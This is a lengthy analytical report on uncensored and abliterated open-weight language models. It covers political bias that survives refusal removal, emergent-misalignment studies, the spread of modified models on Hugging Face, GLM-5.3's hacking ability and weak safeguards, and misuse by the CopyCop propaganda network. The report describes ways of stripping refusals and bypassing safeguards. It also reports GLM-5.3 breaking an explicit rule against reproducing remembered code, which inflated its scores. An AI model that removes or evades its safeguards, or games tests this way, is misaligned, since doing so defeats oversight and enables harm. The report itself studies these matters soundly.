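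Liu and colleagues had two people mark a sample of 480 replies without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, which closely matched theirs. That check covered refusals, and a claim that a model has been decensored needs the same check for slant. The judge should also be unrelated to the models it marks. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* rated OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the least biased model, but used a closely related model as the judge.

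## Whether retuning removes values or replaces them

People who modify models disagree about what happens to a model's values, meaning the standards that determine whose claims it states as fact, what it condemns and when it will help. The thin-layer view is that values sit on top of a neutral store of knowledge and can be stripped off. The diffuse view is that they run through the whole model, so removing one restriction disturbs other behaviour and leaves much of the maker's outlook in place. The replacement view is that every modifier puts other values in place of the ones removed. Each view fits part of the evidence: refusals are easy to remove, but the knowledge beneath them isn't neutral, and retraining brings in the modifier's own judgements.

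### What lies beneath the refusals

The main support for the thin-layer view is that it takes little to stop a model refusing. Abliteration costs a few dollars and needs no new example answers, and R1-0528 turned out to contain most of the facts it normally withheld. Refusals and knowledge therefore seem largely separable. But a small edit can have wide effects, so its size is poor evidence of how much it changes the model. A model that no longer refuses can also still give biased answers.

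Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested what remains. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, compared two models with abliterated copies: Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements, one in line with Taiwan's position and the other with Beijing's. The score for a pair is

*P*(yes to Taiwan's statement) − *P*(yes to Beijing's statement)

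where *P* is the probability that the model answers yes. A score of +1 means full agreement with Taiwan and −1 full agreement with Beijing. The subtraction cancels out a general tendency to say yes.

Ko asked in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified characters used in mainland China. The simplified version was a character-by-character conversion of the traditional one, so the two had identical content. The table gives the average over 16 pairs about sovereignty.

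| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

The original Qwen refused in 23 of 27 answers about the events of 1989, and the abliterated copy never refused. Abliteration also moved Qwen towards Taiwan's position, so some of its slant was apparently tied to its refusals. But the abliterated copy still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 77% to 98% depending on the script or language. Bolt had almost never refused in the first place, and its position barely changed.

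Bolt's answers depended far more on whether a statement was in simplified or traditional characters than on the edit. The original model agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 91% in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap. The likely cause is the Chinese text that models learn from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's vocabulary 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. The sample isn't the training data of either model, so this explanation is an inference.

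If the inference is right, even an American model's underlying knowledge has a political tilt before anyone removes its refusals. Developers add to that tilt when they select the training text. Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* points out that companies filter out harmful material before training without fully disclosing their criteria, and argues that they can build in values this way.

The last row of the table gives the thin-layer view some support. Four sentences of instructions moved the abliterated Qwen almost completely to Taiwan's position, so its stance is a default that a user can override without changing the weights. However, the instructions stated the facts that Ko then asked about, so the high scores measure how readily Qwen follows its instructions rather than what it would say without them.

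### Narrow training with broad effects

Striking evidence for the diffuse view comes from outside research on decensoring. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. If training a model in one bad habit changes its moral judgements elsewhere, the habit and the judgements presumably depend on some of the same internal mechanisms.

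*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) suggests that narrow training can make a model behave badly in general because this is a more stable and efficient solution than learning only the narrow task, though a model can do that too. Good values instilled early did not prevent the change in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports that four models with different pre-training all became misaligned after narrow training on bad advice, including one that had behaved much better beforehand.

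Later work has made the effect look less general. The original study's headline rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, and the rate on 48 preregistered questions was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the finding in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, training each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code.

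They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with ending the friendship when trained on secure code, and with confronting the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before it did, so stopping early could usually prevent it. A modifier can therefore often change one behaviour without changing the rest.

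The spread also has limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before training to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. After training, the model gave less harmful answers to less similar questions, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, and kept the content the same, misalignment also fell by about half on average.

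Other results are also evidence against the idea that a model has a single setting for good or bad values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the recovery.

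An experiment with respectable training data is more relevant to political decensoring, which doesn't involve deliberately bad code or dangerous advice. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one version of GPT-4.1 on free-market answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose.

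Each model shifted in the direction of its political leaning on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes. Asked for its view of Black people, the right-leaning model responded that remaining disparities were mainly due to skills and preferences, not discrimination. Asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model responded that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity consultant, moved the model left almost as far as training on the left-leaning economics did.

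A third set of answers, meant to be balanced, also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The original model may have leaned left, so that training on balanced answers shifted it rightward, or the answers may have leaned right without their writers noticing. Either way, someone retuning a model can't guarantee a neutral result by writing examples that seem neutral.

The effect was weaker on an open-weight model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which shifted by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 for GPT-4.1. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. Shifts on an established set of opinion-poll questions were small. The economics models did as well as before on school mathematics, so a test of ability would not have detected the shifts. Perplexity's tests of R1 1776 covered censored topics and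 general ability, so they would not have revealed a change in its views on crime or the environment either.

### Who decides what is unbiased

Retraining best fits the view that retuning replaces values, because someone has to choose the new answers. Perplexity says R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company's own account of the work, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, shows that this description rests on many judgements.

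Perplexity's experts chose only topics "known to be censored by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), which leaves out any subject that American companies teach their models to avoid. The prompts came from users who had agreed to let the company train on their prompts, so they reflect what those users wanted to know. Perplexity did not name the sources of the answers, as The Decoder noted.

According to DeepLearning.AI, Perplexity's human and AI judges rated all of R1 1776's answers as uncensored, while the original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions. GPT-4o also got a perfect score, which is unsurprising because the questions covered Chinese taboos. A list of subjects that American companies restrict might have produced a different ranking. A one-sided answer could also be rated uncensored, so "unbiased" here means only free of one particular bias. DeepLearning.AI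 praised the project for making a model reflect "the user's values instead", but users supplied only the questions, and Perplexity decided how the model should answer them.

R1 1776 does more than swap Chinese propaganda for American propaganda. Chinese troops killed protesters in 1989, and a model that reports this is more accurate than one that refuses to discuss it. The view that retuning replaces one set of values with another is stronger on questions that facts can't settle, such as whether Taiwan should become formally independent. Ko recommends scoring factual questions and value questions separately.

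Even factual tests depend on wording and scoring. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with the state's official name followed by the island's, "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", and wrote out the full name of the People's Republic, every model moved towards Taiwan's position. Ko also examined two sets of automatic scoring rules written to detect Beijing's talking points, one of them from Ko's own earlier benchmark. Together they failed 89 of the original Bolt's answers, but 64 of these never asserted Beijing's position. Many of the 64 only reported or denied China's claim, and failed because they contained a forbidden phrase.

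Ko, a legislator, proposes Taiwan's constitution as the standard for factual questions and concedes that it isn't neutral, since no standard is. Ko openly takes Taiwan's side but publishes results for both wordings, so readers can apply a different standard.

Microsoft was more open than Perplexity about replacing one standard with another. It made MAI-DS-R1 answer on political subjects that R1 blocked, but kept it restrictive about "truly harmful or explicitly disallowed content". Microsoft decided which of R1's refusals were illegitimate and where R1 had refused too little. It also warns that the political answers could conflict with local laws, and leaves compliance to whoever runs the model. People can see roughly where Microsoft drew the line, so its standard is easier to criticise than a claim to have no standard.

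### The case for an answering machine

Some modifiers reject the idea that a model should have standards of this kind. Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, set out the best-known argument for this view in *Uncensored Models* in 2023. Open models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Hartford argues that they therefore inherited its refusals, its deference to American law and popular culture, and "a liberal and progressive political bias". He accepts that a public chatbot should decline to explain how to make bombs. But he argues that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model" and that no single company should set the standard for everyone.

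Hartford also argues that novelists need villains who do terrible things, and that curiosity about how a bomb works is different from building one. Above all, he writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to a knife, a car or a lighter, and holds the user responsible for what happens. He also wants what he calls composable alignment, in which each group starts from a model with no built-in values and adds its own.

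The argument from ownership is strong for private uses such as fiction. It is weaker where an answer could harm other people, who have no say in the computer owner's wishes. Unlike a knife, a capable model can also supply expertise the user lacks.

Composable alignment has a more practical problem, because it needs a neutral starting point. Ko's abliterated Qwen still favoured Beijing's position in simplified Chinese characters, and a group that built on it would probably inherit that slant. Hartford's method didn't produce a neutral base either. He deleted refusals and answers he considered biased from the training examples, then trained a base model on the rest. A reader asked in the comments how he would recognise a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but judging an answer biased requires a view of what a fair answer would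 be.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the decensoring tool Heretic, makes the more modest claim that removing the restrictions only "turns a model into an answering machine", as he told Stokel-Walker. This is partly right for abliteration. The edit adds no text about Taiwan or anything else, so the opinions that remain come from the model's maker and the training data. The view that retuning replaces values is therefore too strong if it means that everyone who modifies a model gives it new political opinions.

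Unconditional compliance is also a value. Heretic's website promises models that "always follow your instructions". If a user's wishes conflict with another person's safety, such a model always puts the user's wishes first. A defender of these models could answer that a word processor does the same and nobody accuses it of having values. That comparison works when a user asks the model to polish a threatening letter they have already written, but not when they ask it to plan an attack, because the model would then contribute its own judgement and knowledge.

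Compliance may also affect what a model asserts. After abliteration, Bolt's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 22% to 51% in traditional characters. On one wording, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic also rose, from 42% to 60%. These answers conflict, so the edit seems to have made Bolt more agreeable rather than changed its politics. Fafuła's investment models also became more optimistic after abliteration, which might reflect a similar tilt towards positive answers. Neither Ko nor Fafuła compared abliteration with a random edit of the same size, so the link to refusal is uncertain.

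### Adding a state's or a movement's views

The same techniques can add an ideology. The clearest evidence comes from experiments. Naseh and colleagues used 30 of R1's answers to make a small model censor questions about Taiwan. Graham and colleagues similarly shifted models toward the political left and right, and warn that someone could deliberately write training data that passes a company's moderation checks and still shifts a model's politics.

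Ko's system prompt gave a Chinese model the position of Taiwan's government, which Beijing doesn't recognise. Ko expects a prompt with the opposite message would work as well, but did not test one. Ko also built a direction for political stance from 144 pairs of prompts and added it to the abliterated Bolt's internal activity while the model ran. On eight new pairs of statements, this moved the model towards Taiwan's position by only 0.04 to 0.06. Reversing the direction at the same strength moved it towards Beijing's by 0.07 to 0.11, and doubling the strength moved it by about 0.2. The shift towards Taiwan's position was smaller partly because the model already scored well on the new statements and had little room to rise.

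Graham and colleagues suggest a low-compute way to preview the political effects of retraining. They put five training examples in the unmodified model's prompt and asked it about other subjects. Its answers usually shifted in the same direction as the retrained model's, though not as far, and sometimes they didn't shift when the retrained model's did. The preview requires access to the training examples, so outsiders can't use it on R1 1776.

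## How modified models spread and what they are used for

Most people who run a modified model did not modify it themselves. One person alters the weights, another shrinks the model so it can run on an ordinary computer, and someone else builds a chatbot or other tool with it. Researchers can count the models and their copies fairly well because both are posted on public websites. Use is harder to measure because a model run on a private machine leaves no public record, and there is even less good evidence of harm.

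### From one altered model to several copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by 10a Labs, gives the most detailed account of this chain. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and the model rejected about 30% as false matches. The other 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 training datasets.

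In this study, an original is a model whose safety behaviour someone has deliberately changed. Redistributors made copies of the originals, mostly in formats that suit home computers. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Other producers' originals average about two.

Producers and redistributors are mostly different people, and only 24% of producers also published copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Redistribution is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest made 36%, using a partly automated system that takes requests from the public. The operator of the third account claims to belong to the largest one's team, so the 52% may come from two groups.

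This copying makes a modified model hard to withdraw. If its producer deletes it, the copies remain in other people's accounts, often in several formats. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply. This is plausible, but 10a Labs did not track any deleted model to see how many copies survived. The second-largest redistributor's account has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and the study does not report how many of the account's 936 copies still exist elsewhere.

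The study also did not test how the copies behave. Perplexity's R1 1776 regained some of its political refusals when compressed to 8 bits, so a compressed copy can behave differently from the model its producer tested. The 8,164 copies are therefore known only to be labelled or described as uncensored, and some may still refuse many requests.

### Other counts

10a Labs summarises two academic studies from 2025 that arrived at different totals for uncensored models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* profiled 8,608 of them on Hugging Face. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Zilong Lin and colleagues started with a small set of known uncensored models, represented the wider collection as a network, and trained a program to recognise further examples from their connections. The program identified about 11,000.

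| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals found by 10a Labs |
| 12,360 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and datasets found by 10a Labs |
| 8,608 | Published September 2025 | Models profiled by Sokhansanj |
| About 11,000 | Published 2025 | Models identified by Zilong Lin and colleagues |
| More than 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with tags such as "uncensored", counted by Stokel-Walker |

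Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. At the monthly rate that 10a Labs reports, there were fewer than 2,000 originals by September 2025. Sokhansanj's total is more than four times that, so it very likely includes repackaged copies or is based on a looser definition. Stokel-Walker's count is the latest but far from the largest, perhaps because it relied on tags and many uploaders don't use them.

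Sokhansanj also measured behaviour and found that the uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. About a quarter of the requests failed even though the models' makers advertised them as unrestricted, but some of those failures may have been muddled answers rather than refusals.

The two studies seem to disagree about how concentrated production is. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of producers accounted for 60% of the models. 10a Labs describes production as widely spread, but in its data 22 accounts, about 2% of producers, made 31% of the originals. A small group of producers makes many models, while many others published one and stopped. If Sokhansanj's total includes copies, the large redistributors would also make production look more concentrated than it is.

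### What Heretic changed

Before November 2025, abliterating a model required some understanding of its internal workings. Weidmann's tool Heretic then automated the procedure. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

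Heretic does not account for all of that increase. It produced 54% of the 338 originals a month in early 2026, so producers were apparently making about 155 a month by other means, roughly 75% more than the earlier average. Production may already have been growing before Heretic appeared, which a single average over 22 months would hide. Some Heretic users would also have managed with an older tool. But 21% of all the originals carry no information about method, and Heretic could have produced some of the recent ones among them.

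Heretic's effect on who takes part is clearer. The number of producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055 in those few months. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning, even though Heretic's users had much less time to publish a second. The tool therefore seems to have created regular producers as well as curious beginners.

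A rise in the number of models does not necessarily mean they are used more. New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was released. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to a popular program for running models on one's own computer, which has a built-in catalogue. The catalogue was maturing at about that time, and 43% of the applications mention the program in their documentation. However, developers were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, and the study did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models.

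### The models people choose to alter

Chinese models were the basis for 38% of the collection, and Western models for 57%. Alibaba's Qwen family made up four-fifths of the Chinese share. Meta's Llama made up about half of the Western share, and Google's Gemma and models from the French company Mistral made up most of the rest. The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% at the start of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%.

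The 38% does not measure how many people are undoing Chinese censorship, because the study defines uncensoring as the removal of safety restrictions and has no separate category for political ones. Producers also seem to choose Qwen because it is good and widely available. Two of the most prolific producers still worked mainly on Western models, which made up 83% and 69% of their output, and the large redistributors copy Chinese and Western models alike.

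Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the collection, because they run on a laptop or a gaming computer. They are much weaker than the models that worry governments. The number of uncensored models is therefore a poor measure of how much dangerous ability is in circulation, since one large model could matter more than a thousand small ones.

### What people build with them

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. The rest included applications for sexual role-play, storytelling and programming help. About 110 of the applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where a chatbot can reach people who would not install a model themselves.

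The Dolphin family powers 30% of the applications, though it makes up a far smaller share of the models. This is mainly because it is in a popular program's catalogue, so developers can add it with almost no effort. Developers evidently care more about convenience than about having the newest or most thoroughly altered model.

The study classes 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers tools designed for hacking, fraud or making malware, as well as a broad category of "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs dedicated to generating malware, so even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be something else, such as chatbots or sexual content.

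The other 1,232 applications, or 75%, are classed as ambiguous, meaning they could serve good or bad purposes. The scheme has no category for legitimate use, so an interactive novel and a tool for testing a company's own network would both count as ambiguous at best. The ambiguous label therefore does not show whether an application is legitimate or criminal.

A further weakness is that one AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. Suppose that the true share of malicious applications is *p*, that the classifier catches a share *s* of them, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. The share it reports is then

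*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

10a Labs acknowledges that it did not measure how often the classifier flags harmless applications or misses malicious ones. If the classifier catches every malicious application but also flags a tenth of the harmless ones, a reported share of 25% means a true share of about 17%. If it flags no harmless applications but misses a fifth of the malicious ones, the true share is about 31%. The counts of original models and copies have the same problem, though a model's name and description usually show its purpose more clearly than an application's code does.

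The search also missed Chinese hosting sites, private collections and models that people pass on directly. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches. People planning serious crimes have little reason to publish their code, so the public applications probably leave out the most dangerous users and overrepresent people showing off.

Most of the public projects are small. Together they have about 11,600 stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of around seven each. Two hacking and malware tools from the same developer had 201 and 25 stars. Both run on an ordinary Dolphin model, and the malicious part is in the instructions and the software around it. Stars measure interest rather than use, and a tool with very few stars could still do damage.

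### Companies that sell unrestricted models

Customers can also rent an uncensored model instead of running one themselves. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and sound, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as some it advertises as uncensored. Its standard uncensored text model costs only $0.20 per million input tokens.

Venice uses hobbyists' work and also supplies them with models. Hartford made a Dolphin model for Venice, and after Venice published it, community redistributors produced 73 repackaged versions. 10a Labs found 77 applications that use either this model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice also sells a small Z.ai model that someone altered with Heretic, a free tool from one developer, and began selling it within months of the tool's release.

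Abliteration, the Palo Alto startup, altered GLM-5.3 itself and sells access through an API instead of offering the modified weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It promotes the model for offensive cyber operations, red teaming and tests of AI agents, tasks that other models often decline. Z.ai had planned to publish the original weights in late August, so Abliteration apparently had its version on sale within days.

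Because Abliteration keeps the weights private, redistributors can't copy the altered model, and the company could screen its customers, keep records and cut off anyone who misuses the service, though it may not do so effectively. A determined customer could still download the original GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals without Abliteration's help. But running a model of that size takes expensive hardware, and access to that hardware is probably much of what the company sells.

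### How capable GLM-5.3 is

GLM-5.3 became the centre of the argument about open weights in 2026 because of its hacking ability. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the model's maker, Z.ai, trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then held back the weights for two weeks. In September, CAISI found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

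Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills, and GLM-5.3 is better at the first. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, the restricted Anthropic model:

| Z.ai's measure | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
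| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 compares better with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic announced in the spring. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, chance could easily produce that difference.

These results suggest that open models match the hacking ability of the best closed models after a delay of some months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous generation, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by four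 to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In the American assessment, CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of a Claude model released about four months earlier, which fits AISI's range.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. GLM-5.2 had come out only in June.

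Some of the test scores may exaggerate what the model could do against an unfamiliar target. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code. It repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Remembered code is less useful to an attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models, though, so it doesn't obviously change the comparison with them.

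Irregular's more realistic test consisted of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own tools when they failed. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

### How little its safeguards hold

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 tasks. Irregular used the official release, which nobody had modified.

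*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards conducted for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

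Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits from a finding like this. So does OpenAI. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with leading hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Irregular's result is consistent with Anthropic's, and so are CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, which never refused practical work on exploits. The comparison with Claude is less informative, because Claude runs behind its maker's filters and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 does not.

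If the official GLM-5.3 already helps with most hacking tasks, an abliterated copy adds fairly little for an attacker, perhaps only saving them from rewording requests. The danger then comes mainly from Z.ai's decision to train and release such a model, rather than from the people who modify it. Modification would matter much more for an equally capable model that firmly refused these tasks.

### Whether attackers have used it

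By 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point in a post that Blanco summarises, and argued that it weakens the case for banning open models. It is a reasonable objection to predictions of immediate disaster. A model can be good at hacking in a laboratory and still make little difference to criminals who already have working methods.

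However, the observation covers only a few weeks, and victims can take much longer to discover and investigate a break-in. Tracing an attack to a particular model is even harder. When someone misuses Claude, Anthropic can see the requests on its own servers, and its public reports on criminals and spies using AI draw on such records. Nobody has equivalent records for a model running on an attacker's own machine. Closed models will therefore be overrepresented among known cases even if attackers prefer open ones, and the lack of a publicly known attack using GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that none occurred.

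Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects the change in cybercrime to come from private use. Saxe thinks no single task holds criminals back, so a better tool for finding flaws would not transform their business. An agent that helps at every stage, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, could do so if one person can supervise several agents at once. This is a forecast about how criminals organise their work, which tests like Irregular's don't measure. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as the American models it rivals, which matters for crimes that depend on volume.

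There is some direct evidence that criminals strip restrictions from open models. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues examined underground markets for AI services and, according to 10a Labs, identified techniques that sellers used to remove safeguards. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious product listing. It shows that such services exist but doesn't establish how much harm their customers did with them.

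### CopyCop

One of the better documented misuses is propaganda by CopyCop, a covert Russian network that runs fake news websites, mostly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counted at least 300 sites that the network had set up that year, posing as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers in the United States, France, Canada, Germany and elsewhere. The company believes CopyCop probably writes many of its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, running on the network's own servers.

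Several pieces of evidence support this. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, the American whom Recorded Future considers CopyCop's likely operator complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in retraining Western models. In a later interview on French television, his screen showed a script that called a program for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for such a system on servers linked to him. The US Treasury and the Washington Post had already reported that Russian military intelligence was paying for the hardware.

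The evidence that CopyCop runs its own models is therefore good, but Recorded Future's identification of the exact model is much less certain. One article contained a stray line in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. That is close to the cutoff for a Llama 3 model but doesn't match it, and models often misstate their cutoffs. Recorded Future then named two candidates, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions.

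The model's modification may have caused some of the errors in the network's articles. One article, about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities, ended with the model's comment that "the tone is objective and factual". Others began with a request for clearer instructions. Decensoring can make a model worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future suggests that it did so here. But the models it identifies as candidates have only about 8 billion weights, and models that small make such mistakes even without modification.

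It's also unclear how much the removal of refusals contributed to the operation. Most of the AI-written articles are rewritten real news stories, which make a fake site look established, and an ordinary open model would rewrite most news stories on request. The uncensored version presumably helped when the rewriting had to favour Russia, and running it privately meant that no Western company could close the account. Forged documents, staged interviews and deepfake videos attract the readers, and a separate organisation in Moscow probably made much of that material. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or had any mention on social media.

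The operator objected more to slant than to refusals. He wanted a model trained "from the Russian perspective". Removing the restrictions was a first step, and training on the TASS articles was meant to supply that perspective. Recorded Future does not establish whether that training took place.

### Legitimate uses

Among legitimate uses, security work has the clearest need for an unrestricted model. People who defend a network have to find its weaknesses first, and many of their requests look just like an attacker's. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists code review, sorting reported flaws by urgency and investigating incidents among the tasks that open models can speed up. Defenders can also run such a model without sending confidential code to another company, but their organisation then has to provide the access controls, records and monitoring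 that a hosted service would normally include.

Even critics such as Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. They report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The benefit depends on defenders getting the tool and repairing the flaws before attackers exploit them, which is easier for a large software company than for a hospital or a small town.

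People working outside security also need models that don't refuse requests. For example, researchers have tested abliterated models for military and criminal-court work. Document-processing programs are about as common as cybersecurity tools in the 10a Labs collection, and some of their developers may only want a model that doesn't stop halfway through a batch of police reports or medical files.

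Content moderation is a plausible use with less evidence behind it. Someone building a filter for threats or extremist propaganda needs many examples of such material, which ordinary models often refuse to write. Abliteration hopes to sell to content moderators, but that doesn't show that any of them use its product.

Fiction accounts for a small share of the applications. 10a Labs counted 76 for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling, most of them small personal projects averaging fewer than four stars. 10a Labs does not describe what the stories contain. Not all the major makers refuse sexual writing about adults, so much of this demand may have nothing to do with the harms that safety restrictions are meant to prevent. Writers of crime novels or war stories would be harder to identify, because they can use a general chatbot, the largest category in the collection.

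Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of the company's Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic and the people who publish abliterated models therefore agree that some users need an AI system that doesn't refuse, but they disagree about whether anyone should check who those users are.

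## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

Few laws make anyone responsible for the act of removing a model's restrictions itself. In the European Union, almost all modifiers fall far below the threshold at which the AI Act imposes duties. A new EU product liability law, which applies from 9 December 2026, mainly covers people who supply altered models commercially. In the United States, most cases fall under ordinary negligence law, while China holds whoever offers a model to the public responsible. Several popular licences allow users to remove restrictions, and model makers seem to do little to enforce the licences that don't.

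### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act covers providers based anywhere in the world, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. R1's training took more than thirty times that many.

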